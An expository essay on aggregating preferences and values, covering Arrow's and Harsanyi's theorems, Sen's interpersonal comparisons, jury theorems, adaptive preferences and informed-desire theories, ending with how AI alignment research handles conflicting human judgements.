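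Elizabeth Anderson argued more generally in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that we value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. Mises, by contrast, had claimed that there is "only one pattern of preferring", whether a man chooses a lover, a friend, a painting or a loaf of bread. We use bread, admire a painting, and love or respect a person, and each attitude requires different treatment. On her account, markets suit things that we may properly just use, so someone who asks what price a friend's loyalty would fetch has misunderstood friendship.

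Economists reply that willingness to pay can include anything a person cares about. Since John Krutilla's work in 1967, many have counted what people would pay to preserve a place they never expect to visit. Sagoff's students were willing to give up a ski resort for the sake of the valley, and an economist could ask how much more they would give up. Economists also argue that a choice has a cost even when people refuse to name a price, since money that a government spends on protecting a valley can't also pay for a clinic. Hazlitt accused people who call our ends "irreducibly pluralistic" of refusing to face the question of how we choose between them. The IEA's *Prices and values* suggests that people who call something "valuable beyond price" often mean that they value it highly and fear that others don't.

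These replies show that citizens need to know what the valley would cost them, but they don't show that the highest total bid should decide its future. Suppose a thousand people think a defendant is guilty and would each pay $100 to see him convicted, while his friends could raise only $5,000 to see him acquitted. A judge who compared the sums would learn how strongly people felt and how much money they had, but nothing about what the defendant did. Sagoff's students likewise gave an opinion about what the government should do, and we can ask whether their reasons were good. Their bids would help answer that only if people with better reasons tended to offer more.

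Hazlitt's reply also fits badly with his own view that people can rank their ends without measuring how much they prefer one to another. If so, citizens can decide that a wild valley is better than a ski resort, or that a clinic is better than either, without first putting a price on each. They still have to settle what to do when their rankings differ, and Jevons didn't expect his theory to tell them. He thought economics dealt with the lowest rank of feelings, and that a "higher calculus of moral right and wrong" would be needed to show how a person should use wealth for the good of others. The dispute over Mineral King ended in 1978, when Congress made the valley part of Sequoia National Park.

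## What different aggregation rules need to know

People who rank a wild valley, a clinic and a ski resort differently need an aggregation rule, which turns the preferences or utilities of many people into one ranking or choice. Majority voting, the most familiar rule, places one option above another if more people prefer it, so it uses only the order in which each person ranks the two. Suppose three citizens have these rankings.

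| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Valley | Clinic | Resort |
| Dan | Clinic | Resort | Valley |
| Eve | Resort | Valley | Clinic |

Cora and Eve prefer the valley to the clinic, Cora and Dan prefer the clinic to the resort, and Dan and Eve prefer the resort to the valley. Each option loses to another by two votes to one. The majority's ranking is not transitive, even though each citizen's is. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the citizens first vote between the clinic and the resort and then put the winner against the valley, the valley wins. If they begin with the valley and the clinic, the resort wins.

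### Arrow's theorem

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a better rule could avoid this. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, puts Arrow's requirements in roughly these terms:

- Whatever rankings people have, the rule produces a complete and transitive ranking of the options.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
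- The rule ranks any two options by looking only at how people rank those two. This condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people, even though each condition looks modest.

The citizens' cycle shows why. Suppose a rule meets the first three conditions. A group is decisive if the rule follows its members whenever they all agree about two options, even if everyone else disagrees. The whole population is decisive because the rule respects unanimity. Suppose that in a decisive group of two or more, some members have Cora's ranking and the rest have Dan's, while everyone outside the group has Eve's. Everyone in the group prefers the clinic to the resort, so the rule must rank the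 clinic higher.

The rule must also rank the valley against the clinic. If it ranks the valley at least as high as the clinic, then by transitivity it ranks the valley above the resort, which only the people with Cora's ranking prefer. If it ranks the clinic above the valley, only the people with Dan's ranking prefer that. Either way, part of the group has prevailed against everyone else on one pair of options. By independence, it will prevail again whenever people divide the same way over that pair, and a similar argument extends its power to every other pair. Every decisive group of two or more therefore contains a smaller decisive group, and if we keep dividing, we end with a single person, who is a dictator.

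Majority voting avoids dictatorship by giving up transitivity, while the Borda count gives up independence instead. With three options, the Borda count gives each person's favourite 2 points, the next 1 and the last 0. Suppose three citizens rank the valley first, the clinic second and the resort third, while two others rank the clinic first, the resort second and the valley third. The clinic wins with 7 points, against 6 for the valley and 2 for the resort. If those two citizens then move the resort below the valley, the valley wins by 8 points to 7. The order of the valley and the clinic has reversed, although nobody has changed how they rank those two. The two citizens could also make the clinic win again by falsely ranking the resort above the valley.

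### What Sen let the rule see

Arrow's rule uses only people's rankings of the options. Suppose two rich people and one poor person vote on how to divide a cake, and each wants as much as possible. The rich people can outvote the poor one and share her slice, and the rankings don't show that she is poor. According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, it is impossible to draw any interesting conclusions about inequality without comparisons between people.

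Amartya Sen's framework replaces each person's ranking with a utility function, which assigns a number to every option. These numbers may contain more information than we have, so the framework also requires invariance. If two sets of numbers represent the same facts about people's well-being, the aggregation rule must rank the options the same way for both. When the only facts are each person's ranking, we can apply a different increasing transformation to each person's numbers without changing those facts, and Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds.

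Sen proved that interval scales for each person don't help by themselves. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, quotes his comment that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons". Under independence, the rule can use only the numbers for the two options it is ranking. An interval scale lets us compare gaps, but two options have only one gap between them. From Ann's 10 for the practice room and 4 for the workshop, we can therefore tell only that she prefers the practice room, because with another zero and unit her numbers could be 1,000 and 0, or 0.001 and 0.

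If we can compare how well off different people are, we can use maximin, which ranks options by how well off the worst-off person is. If we can compare people's gains and losses, we can use the utilitarian sum. Both rules meet Arrow's other conditions once we restate those conditions for utilities. Sen concluded that Arrow's theorem was so restrictive because it left out these comparisons. However, all the conditions contribute to the contradiction, so allowing comparisons is not the only possible way to avoid it.

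The table lists several rules and the information each one uses. It includes the zero-one rule, which gives everyone the same range, and a total that can compare populations of different sizes. The last column applies each rule to Ann and Bob's choice between a practice room (10 for her, 3 for him) and a workshop (4 for her, 8 for him), with an empty room (0 for both) as a third option. The results for the last three rules assume the numbers are comparable as they stand.

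| Rule | What it needs to know | Changes to the numbers that never affect the result | Ann and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | How each person ranks the two options | Any increasing change, which may differ between people | Tie |
| Borda count | How each person ranks all the options | The same | Tie |
| Zero-one rule | Each person's gains as shares of her own range | Multiply by a positive number and add a constant, both of which may differ between people | Workshop |
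| Maximin | Who is better off than whom | Any increasing change, if it is the same for everyone | Workshop |
| Utilitarian sum, fixed population | How one person's gain compares with another's loss | Multiply everyone's by the same positive number and add a constant, which may differ between people | Practice room |
| Total, populations of different sizes | Comparable gains and levels, and a true zero | Multiply everyone's by the same positive number | Practice room |

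The information available can greatly narrow the choice of rule. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) surveys the main results. Suppose we can compare people's levels of well-being but not their gains, and we want a rule that treats everyone alike, favors any change that benefits everyone, and never reverses a clear ranking because of a tiny change. Such a rule must rank outcomes only by the well-being of whoever is in one fixed position, such as the worst-off, the second worst-off or even the best-off. It can't balance one person's gain against another's loss.

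If we can compare both levels and gains, four conditions leave two main candidates for a society of three or more people. The rule must treat everyone alike, count it as an improvement when someone gains and nobody loses, not depend on people whose well-being is the same either way, and not always favour inequality between two people. It then either follows the utilitarian sum, except perhaps when sums are tied, or is leximin, a version of maximin that breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off person.

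More measurement won't decide between leximin and the utilitarian sum. *Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel 2021) gives an example with two people. Leximin ranks levels of 1 and 3 above levels of 1 and 2, but it reverses this ranking if the first person's level in the better outcome falls even slightly below 1. The utilitarian sum has no such jump, but it allows a large enough gain to someone well off to outweigh a real loss to someone badly off.

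### Comparisons of something else

In the 1970s, social choice theorists often said that a society must either compare people's well-being or accept a dictator. Baccelli, like most of his colleagues today, thinks this is false. The Borda count uses only rankings and has no dictator. The zero-one rule, which theorists call relative utilitarianism, needs only an interval scale for each person. Both rules violate independence. For example, when Bob's allergy to lilies changed the result under the zero-one rule, an option that nobody wanted affected the ranking of the other two.

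Baccelli thinks it is misleading to conclude, as many theorists have, that we must choose between comparing people's well-being and giving up independence. In his view, giving up independence helps only by allowing other kinds of comparison. The Borda count compares places in people's rankings, so one place up for Cora balances one place down for Dan, even if Cora hardly cares and Dan cares desperately. The zero-one rule compares shares of people's ranges. Baccelli counts these shares, but not places in a ranking, as information about well-being.

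Multiplying people's numbers together keeps independence without assuming a common unit, as long as everyone's well-being is positive and has a true zero. For Ann and Bob, the practice room scores 10 × 3 = 30 and the workshop 4 × 8 = 32. If we double Bob's numbers, the scores become 60 and 64, and the workshop still wins. The rule in effect compares proportions: the practice room is worth 2.5 times as much as the workshop to Ann, while the workshop is worth about 2.7 times as much as the practice room to Bob. But if we add 1 to each of Bob's numbers, the practice room wins by 40 to 36. The numbers for the flat have only a conventional zero, so we can't use this rule on them.

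Baccelli therefore revises the old claim to say that an acceptable rule must compare some facts about individuals, though not necessarily facts about well-being. Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had considered a similar claim and thought it "may not be very profound", since even choosing a dictator requires comparing people in some way. Baccelli replies that his version explains what the various escapes from Arrow's theorem have in common. The revised claim also matters in practice, because someone who chooses the Borda count to avoid comparing people still has to say why one place in Cora's ranking should count as much as one place in Dan's.

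### Harsanyi's theorem

The utilitarian sum doesn't have to come from comparisons of well-being that someone has already made. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad effects of an act on everyone, but, as Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out, he never explained why they should add. Harsanyi offered a reason in 1955. His aggregation theorem concerns lotteries over outcomes for a fixed population, and it has three premises:

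1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking is the one given by the expected value of

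W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x),

where u₁ to uₙ are the people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and the weights a₁ to aₙ are all positive.

The flat example shows why the result is a sum. A coin toss between the practice room and the workshop has an expected utility of 7 for Ann and 5.5 for Bob. Suppose some other arrangement would give them 7 and 5.5 for certain. It is as good as the coin toss for each of them, so by the third premise it is as good overall. By the second premise, the overall value of the coin toss lies halfway between the values of the practice room and the workshop, so the value of the arrangement does too. The same reasoning works for any odds, so equal steps in Ann's and Bob's utilities always produce equal steps in overall value. Only a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, has this property.

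The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights favour the practice room, and giving Bob twice Ann's weight favours the workshop, but both choices satisfy every premise. The weights also depend on the scales we started with. If we double Bob's numbers, we must halve his weight to keep the same overall ranking, so equal weights can mean equal treatment only if Ann's and Bob's numbers share a common unit.

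Most philosophers have thought that Harsanyi's weights involve comparisons between people, because either his premises or his conclusion contains them. *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (Nebel 2022) disagrees, treating the weights as constants with dimensions instead of pure numbers. This is roughly how a grocer can add up a bill for flour priced per kilo and milk priced per litre without deciding whether a kilo is more than a litre. Similarly, one weight could convert a unit of Ann's well-being into overall good, and another could do the same for Bob's, without implying that either of them gains more. Choosing the weights is still an ethical decision that someone has to make.

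The premises have critics too. If a hospital has one dose of medicine for two equally sick patients, tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving it to one of them. But if the two outcomes are equally good overall, the second premise implies that the coin toss is no better than giving the dose to either patient directly. Peter Diamond raised this difficulty in 1967. Someone who values equality may also reject the third premise. Suppose Ann and Bob can either have 4.9 units each for certain or toss a coin for who gets 10 and who gets 0. The coin toss has the higher expected utility for both, but it is certain to leave them very unequal.

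Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted the mathematics for the sake of argument but objected to calling the result utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to maximise total well-being, while Harsanyi's theorem concerns the utilities that represent rankings of lotteries. Suppose those utilities are the square roots of people's well-being. One plan gives Ann 81 units of well-being and Bob 9, and another gives them 49 and 36. The first plan has more total well-being, 90 against 85, but the second has more total utility, 13 (7 + 6) against 12 (9 + 3). With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula therefore favours the second plan. A critic of utilitarianism who gives priority to the worse off could welcome that result.

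Greaves replies that the objection assumes well-being already had definite amounts for Harsanyi to get wrong. She argues that before decision theory, the meaning of words such as "well-being" did not settle how to turn a person's ranking into amounts. Harsanyi chose one of several ways to do so and showed that, given this choice, overall good is a sum of individual well-being. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Her reply is weaker if people can compare the sizes of changes in their own well-being without thinking about lotteries, because Sen and Weymark could then use those comparisons to define amounts independently of lotteries.

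### Gains, losses and totals

Even if Ann's and Bob's gains share a unit, it doesn't follow that there is such a thing as their total well-being. For a fixed population, the difference between the sums for two options equals the sum of everyone's gains and losses:

Σuᵢ(x) − Σuᵢ(y) = Σ[uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)].

Any constant added to one person's numbers cancels out. When we rank the options by these sums, we are therefore only balancing gains against losses, which Nebel distinguishes from adding up people's well-being.

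The choice of zero matters when the number of people can change, because an extra person's number appears in only one of the totals being compared. Suppose one policy leads to two people at level 5 and another to three people at level 4. The larger population has the greater total, 12 against 10. If we subtract 3 from every person's level, which an interval scale allows, the smaller population has the greater total, 4 against 3. Without a fixed zero, we can't tell which totals to use.

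We could try to do without a zero. Nebel reports that, given some modest assumptions, a rule that is unaffected by where the zero is set must judge an extra life by comparing it with the average. The extra life makes things better if it is above the average and worse if it is below. A terrible consequence is that if everyone were being tortured, it would be an improvement to create more people who were tortured slightly less.

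Some rules need a zero even for a fixed population. Suppose we give priority to the worse off by adding the square roots of people's well-being, and Ann and Bob start out equally badly off. In Nebel's example, we can benefit each of them by 1 unit or benefit Bob alone by 3. If we call their starting level 0, helping both is better, with a total of 2 against about 1.73. If we call it 100, helping Bob alone is better, with about 20.15 against 20.10. The utilitarian sum favours helping Bob alone wherever we put the zero.

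Philosophers have proposed various zeros for well-being, such as the level of a life whose existence makes the world neither better nor worse, or the value of never existing. Nebel objects that calling a level zero doesn't make it zero. The zero of length comes from how rods combine when joined end to end, so he asks what joining could mean for well-being and whether it would satisfy the same axioms.

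One way to add Ann's well-being to Bob's is to join parts of lives. Their total would be the value of one long life that contained a stretch as good as hers followed by a stretch as good as his. Independence requires that the order of the stretches not matter, but many people think a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even if the parts are equally good. The connections between the parts can also matter. For example, years of training to become an astronaut may be worth more if the person later goes into space. The Archimedean axiom is also a problem, because it implies that a long enough life of barely worthwhile moments would be better than any wonderful life of ordinary length.

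We could instead combine whole lives into a population, but then we have to say what is supposed to grow as we add lives. If it is how good the population is, the axioms require that the best population is always the one with the greatest total, which egalitarians deny. If it is the amount of well-being in the population, we have assumed what we set out to show, that well-being comes in amounts that add up. Hardness doesn't, and nobody thinks that a large enough heap of talc contains more of it than a diamond. If it is how good the lives are for the people who live them, the number of lives doesn't seem to matter. When everyone in a small population is better off than anyone in a large one, the small population's lives seem better for those who live them, however many people the large one has.

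A third proposal joins lives in sequence, as if one person lived Britney Spears's life and then Napoleon's, without remembering the first during the second. The total is then still something good for a person. But one person may be unable to live both lives, depending on what makes someone the same person over time. The proposal also implies that repeating a good life is always an improvement, but someone may be glad of their life and not want to live it again. The order of the lives may matter too. It seems worse to work for justice in one life and destroy that work in the next than to do the damage first and then repair it.

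Nebel also considers joining facts that are good for someone, such as the fact that she is happy. This avoids most of these difficulties, but it requires that the good facts in any number of lives have equally good counterparts that could all hold in a single life without affecting one another's value. He leaves open whether well-being can be summed. A hedonist who thinks that a life is as good as the sum of the pleasure in its moments can accept the first proposal, but other people can't take such sums for granted.

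The demand for a zero also relies on Sen's invariance requirement, and in *Ethics without numbers* Nebel doubts that this requirement is as harmless as it looks. If every number doubles, everyone may be twice as well off, or we may have halved the unit. A rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Nebel would apply the rule to the levels of well-being themselves. Water boils at the same temperature whether we write it as 100 degrees Celsius or 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Similarly, under such a rule, it might be bad to create lives below a certain level of well-being, whatever number we use for that level. But someone would still have to explain why that level matters.

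### Nero and the Romans

In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) observed that economists had mostly treated well-being as either fully comparable between people or not comparable at all. He thought it was usually partly comparable. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls Sen's example of asking whether Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost.

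Suppose the burning of Rome left Nero 1 unit better off on his own scale and 100,000 other Romans each 1 unit worse off on theirs. We don't know how these units compare. But even if Nero felt everything a thousand times as strongly as anyone else, the difference Jevons imagined, the Romans' total loss would be a hundred times his gain. So we can know that the fire made things worse even without an exact conversion between the scales.

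Sen turned this into a rule by using a weighted sum in which each person's weight can vary within a range. One option ranks above another if its sum is higher under every set of weights in the range. This can leave some options unranked, just as a range of weights on pay and satisfaction can leave some careers unranked. If we allow any positive weights, we can approve of a change only when nobody loses. If the range contains a single set of weights, we get the complete utilitarian ranking. Between these extremes, the narrower the range, the more options we can rank.

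Ann and Bob can use the same method. Suppose they consider sharing the room on a timetable, which would be worth 9 units to Ann and 6 to Bob. The table shows the totals when one of Bob's units is worth half as much as one of Ann's, the same amount, or twice as much.

| Option | Half | The same | Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice room | 11.5 | 13 | 16 |
| Workshop | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Timetable | 12 | 15 | 21 |

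Whether the practice room or the workshop ranks higher depends on the weights, but the timetable comes first under all of these weights. It has the highest total as long as one of Bob's units is worth more than 1/3 and less than 2.5 of Ann's. Voting wouldn't have settled the choice, because Ann prefers the practice room to the timetable and Bob prefers the workshop to it.

Someone still has to justify the range. Pivato argues that we already make rough comparisons with some confidence. If Zara and her family are safe and healthy while Juan and his are starving in a concentration camp, few people doubt that Zara is better off. He adds that a woman who remembers that she enjoyed the piano less as a teenager is comparing two quite different minds, even though both are her own. A sceptic can answer that memory connects the woman to her younger self, while nothing similar connects two different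 people. But a sceptic who denies that we can judge the fire has to take seriously the possibility that Nero's pleasure outweighed the suffering of 100,000 people.

Pivato thinks rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to move money from the very rich to the very poor, or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague. They are less useful when a council has to choose between a playground and a bus shelter that would help similar numbers of people in similar circumstances. Different reasonable weights may then favour different options, and a more precise sum would only hide that someone had picked the weights.

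## Whether preferences are evidence of value or what value consists in

Suppose the council asks 100 residents to choose between the playground and the bus shelter, and 60 choose the shelter. What the council should conclude depends on why preferences matter. If one option would be better for the town whatever anyone thinks, the answers are evidence about which one it is. Combining them is then a kind of estimation, and some residents must be wrong. If the town does better when more people get what they want, the answers only need to show what residents want, and the council combines them to promote welfare. The council may also owe residents a say because it governs them. It then has to combine their answers fairly, even if some residents are mistaken and others have nothing to gain.

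These aims give weight to different people. One resident is a retired traffic engineer who knows that few buses will stop at the site. Another has three young children and would use the playground every day. A third has no special knowledge and hardly cares. The engineer's answer is the best evidence, the mother has the most to gain, and all three have the same claim to a vote.

Suppose the engineer is right about such questions 90 per cent of the time, and five other residents are each right 60 per cent of the time. All six judge independently, and beforehand the shelter and the playground seemed equally likely to be the better option. The five choose the shelter and the engineer chooses the playground. The five are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely to all choose the shelter if it is better than if it is worse. The engineer is nine times as likely to choose the playground if it is better.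 Together, the answers slightly favour the playground, even though most residents chose the shelter. Weighting answers by reliability is a sensible way to estimate which option is better, but it would be an unacceptable way to count votes.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 Condorcet also gave an argument for trusting majorities. Suppose each judge has the same probability p of picking the correct one of two answers, and the judges' mistakes are unrelated. If p is 0.55, three judges are all right with probability 0.166, and exactly two are right with probability 0.408, so the majority is right about 57 per cent of the time. For 101 judges, we add up the chances that 51 or more are right:

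P = Σ C(101, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from 101. The result is about 84 per cent. With 1,001 judges it is more than 99.9 per cent. But if p is 0.45, a majority of 101 is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and adding more judges makes it worse.

So each judge must be more likely than not to be right about the question at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who are usually right may still be usually wrong about a particular kind of question, such as the verdict in a trial where a lying witness seems honest.

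Independence can fail even in a secret ballot, because the judges' votes may have common causes, such as the same witness or the same hot room. The table gives an invented example.

| Shared evidence | Share of cases | Each judge is right | A majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70% | 70% of the time | Almost always |
| Misleading | 30% | 20% of the time | Almost never |
| All cases | 100% | 55% of the time | About 70% of the time |

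Each judge is still right 55 per cent of the time overall, as before, but the majority is right in 70 per cent of cases instead of 84, and adding more judges wouldn't help. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much information such a group loses. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' correctness, the share of correct answers among N judges varies as much as it would among N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent judges. Here ρ is about 0.21, so by this measure 101 judges are equivalent to between four and five independent ones.

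Even so, the majority does better than a single judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is plausible that larger groups are more reliable, but not that huge ones are infallible. The council needn't keep residents apart, because the encyclopedia also notes that discussion usually improves people's judgement, although it gives them more influences in common.

When the question is about value, we can't easily tell whether each person is more likely to be right than wrong, because we have no independent way to check judgements about lives. There may also be no correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems. If careers in law and music are incomparable, as Raz thought, a 60 per cent majority for law is no evidence that law is better.

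### Preferences that mislead

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, describes a woman who doesn't know that her drink contains arsenic. She may prefer to drink it, but it would be absurd to say that the drink is good for her because she prefers it. Someone who thinks well-being consists in satisfied preferences can answer that she really wants refreshment and is only mistaken about how to get it. That answer works for the drink, but it is less convincing when someone spends twenty years pursuing fame for its own sake because he has a false idea of what being famous is like.

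Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, conclude that welfare is not preference satisfaction, because people with false beliefs may prefer what is worse for them and because people don't always choose for their own sake. Hausman proposes that economists treat preferences as evidence of well-being instead. According to Hersch, this requires that people have true beliefs about their options, are competent judges of what is good for them, and are choosing for their own good. A smoker who wants to stop but lacks the willpower fails the last condition, and so does a hungry man who gives his sandwich to a starving stranger.

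To check these conditions, an economist needs some idea of what is good for people. Hausman thinks platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. But Hersch observes that nobody needs to study people's choices where a platitude settles the matter. In disputed cases, economists would have to assume that people judge as well as they do in the easy ones. Hersch's main objection is that the same reasoning would justify relying on life satisfaction surveys or life expectancy figures. When these conflict with people's choices, Hausman's account gives no reason to trust the choices more. Sarch (2015) likewise argues that defenders of this approach still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough.

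Deprivation can change what people want without giving them false beliefs about their options. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen discussed a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen doubted that the widows were so much healthier, and thought they had learned to expect little. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who lacked a reliable supply of clean water and seemed not to be angry about it until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation.

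If well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, these women lost little by going without clean water until the programme taught them to want it, and the programme may even have made them worse off. If preferences are evidence, we can discount the women's earlier contentment, because it came from having no alternative and would have been much the same however good clean water was. But some adjustments are not distortions. A man who can no longer walk, for example, may take up chess and come to love it. Elster distinguished changes in preference that happen without a person's awareness from those she makes deliberately, and thought it important whether she was free to choose otherwise. This suggests testing the women's earlier preference by providing the water and seeing whether they would willingly give it up. Without some such test, we could dismiss any preference we dislike by calling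 it adaptive.

Expensive tastes raise a question about fairness even when they aren't mistaken. Ronald Dworkin imagined a man, Louis, who deliberately acquires a taste for plovers' eggs and rare claret. If a dinner costing 100 dollars gives Louis as much pleasure as one costing 10 gives his neighbour, then dividing 110 dollars to satisfy them equally means giving Louis 100. Louis may be right that claret is better than beer, and his preference may even be good evidence that it is, since he has tried both. But the quality of the claret doesn't oblige his neighbour to pay for it. Dworkin thought Louis should pay for his own ambitions. G. A. Cohen replied that this depends on whether a person could have avoided the taste. A man who finds ordinary water unbearably sour seems to have a better claim to help than Louis.

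People also have preferences about other people's lives. In 1970 Sen described two men, Prude and Lewd, with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides about his own reading, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so if we also respect unanimous preferences, the ranking is circular.

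One solution is to ignore what each man wants the other to read. Harsanyi similarly excluded sadism, envy and other antisocial preferences from his utilitarian sum. Someone who treats preferences as evidence of value can exclude Prude's wish because Prude knows little about what is good for Lewd, and someone concerned with fairness can argue that Prude is entitled to a say only about himself. The exclusion is harder to justify for someone who thinks that satisfying preferences is what makes things good, because she needs a reason that isn't simply another preference.

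### What a better-informed self would want

One response to these cases is to keep the idea that a person's good depends on what she wants, but to correct her wants first. Peter Railton, whom Loeb (1995) quotes, held that a person's good consists in "what he would want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him even though he doesn't want them.

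Railton asks what the informed person would want his actual self to want, because his informed and actual selves have different needs. A chess beginner may benefit from a book of openings that he would have no use for if he knew everything about the game. Rosati (1995) calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts and notes that they seem to solve the problem of comparing very different lives. Someone who knew exactly what it was like to be a nun and to be an explorer could say which she would want her actual self to become, or whether the two lives tied.

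But this advisor may have little in common with the person she advises. She would have to know what it is like to live thousands of different lives, including lives of cruelty and of faith, and it is hard to imagine what she would still care about. Murphy (1999) summarises two versions of this worry. David Sobel argued that the idealisation removes limitations that are fundamental to how we come to value things at all. Connie Rosati argued that the advisor's wishes may lack authority over the actual person. A devout woman might learn that her fully informed self would want her to leave her convent, and reasonably ask why that should matter to her.

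Railton can reply that the advisor has to take the actual woman's character into account and isn't recommending her own tastes. But he still has to explain why the advisor's advice is good. If she is simply well placed to see which life is better, her wishes are evidence of something that doesn't depend on them, as an expert's are. If her wishes make that life better, Railton has to explain how the wishes of someone so different from the woman could do that. The advisor's knowledge is a good reason to believe her, but it doesn't explain how her wanting something could make it good. Other philosophers still defend the view, for example in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*.

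### Knowing best and having authority

Knowing the true ranking of lives would not entitle someone to make other people live by it. A surgeon who knows that an operation would be best for a patient still must not operate if he understands the risks and refuses. David Estlund applied this point to government in *Democratic Authority* (2008), arguing that expertise alone doesn't entitle anyone to rule.

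People who disagree about the ranking also tend to disagree about who the experts are. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls held that reasonable people in a free society will keep disagreeing about what makes a life good, and that they should settle the most basic political questions by appealing to reasons they can all accept. On this view, the nun and the explorer can both support freedom of religion without agreeing on whose life is better. A fair procedure lets them make decisions together without requiring either to accept the other's ranking.

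Fairness is unlikely to be the only reason for voting, though. Estlund pointed out that tossing a coin also treats everyone equally. A coin toss ignores what people think, but the council could instead draw one ballot at random and follow it. Each resident would then have the same chance of deciding, and popular options would win more often. Few people would want to choose a hospital site that way. They expect a good procedure to be better than chance at finding the right site, or at least one that satisfies more people, so competence still matters.

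Fair procedures also have limits, since a majority vote to enslave a minority would not make slavery permissible. Anyone who says that nobody may impose even a true ranking is making a moral claim, and presumably thinks it would be true even if most people voted against it. So this defence of fair procedures is compatible with objective value. It denies only that knowing which life is better entitles someone to choose it for everyone else.

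### Preferences and wisdom in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with people's intentions or values, also have to decide how to interpret people's judgements. Developers often train a system on people's judgements about which of its responses is better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha et al., 2026) observes that the usual methods treat conflicting judgements as noisy observations of a common truth. If people actually have different values, combining their judgements involves more than estimating such a truth.

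Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences shouldn't be the target of AI alignment. They think people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences can be evidence of these but shouldn't replace them. They also note that the people who compare responses for developers usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would enjoy more. If most users say they would enjoy a system that can write copyrighted stories, that is evidence about their enjoyment, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should build it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

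Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about harmful content. If most judges don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a system that learns from the majority won't avoid it. They suggest giving more weight to the people such content would hurt, either because they tend to know more about the harm or because fairness requires giving them priority. The two reasons can justify giving weight to different people. A linguist who studies insults may recognise a new one before the people it insults do, so her answer would be better evidence, but she wouldn't have the same claim to priority.

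Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each AI system to meet standards suited to its role instead of satisfying preferences. The people the system affects would negotiate these standards. For example, a good assistant would help someone think about a choice between incomparable careers without pretending to know which was better. If people can't agree, developers could use norms that people would hypothetically accept. This proposal faces a problem like Railton's, because somebody has to work out what people would accept, and those people may not recognise the result as their own view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of all possible consequences. That seems likely for self-driving cars, which can follow the rules of the road, but less likely for an assistant that gives advice about abortion.

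Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested a different method on the same subject in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They define values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely a means to something else. For someone choosing a restaurant to meet an old friend, wanting a place that allows an intimate conversation reflects a value, while needing it to be open is just a practical condition. This definition excludes slogans such as "abortion is murder", although there may be a value behind a person's slogan.

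They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do. In another, a parent asked how to deal with a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework. The third was about the weapons rioters used on January 6th. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. It asked about choices they had made and people they admired, then summarised each person's value on a card. About 97 per cent of participants completed a card.

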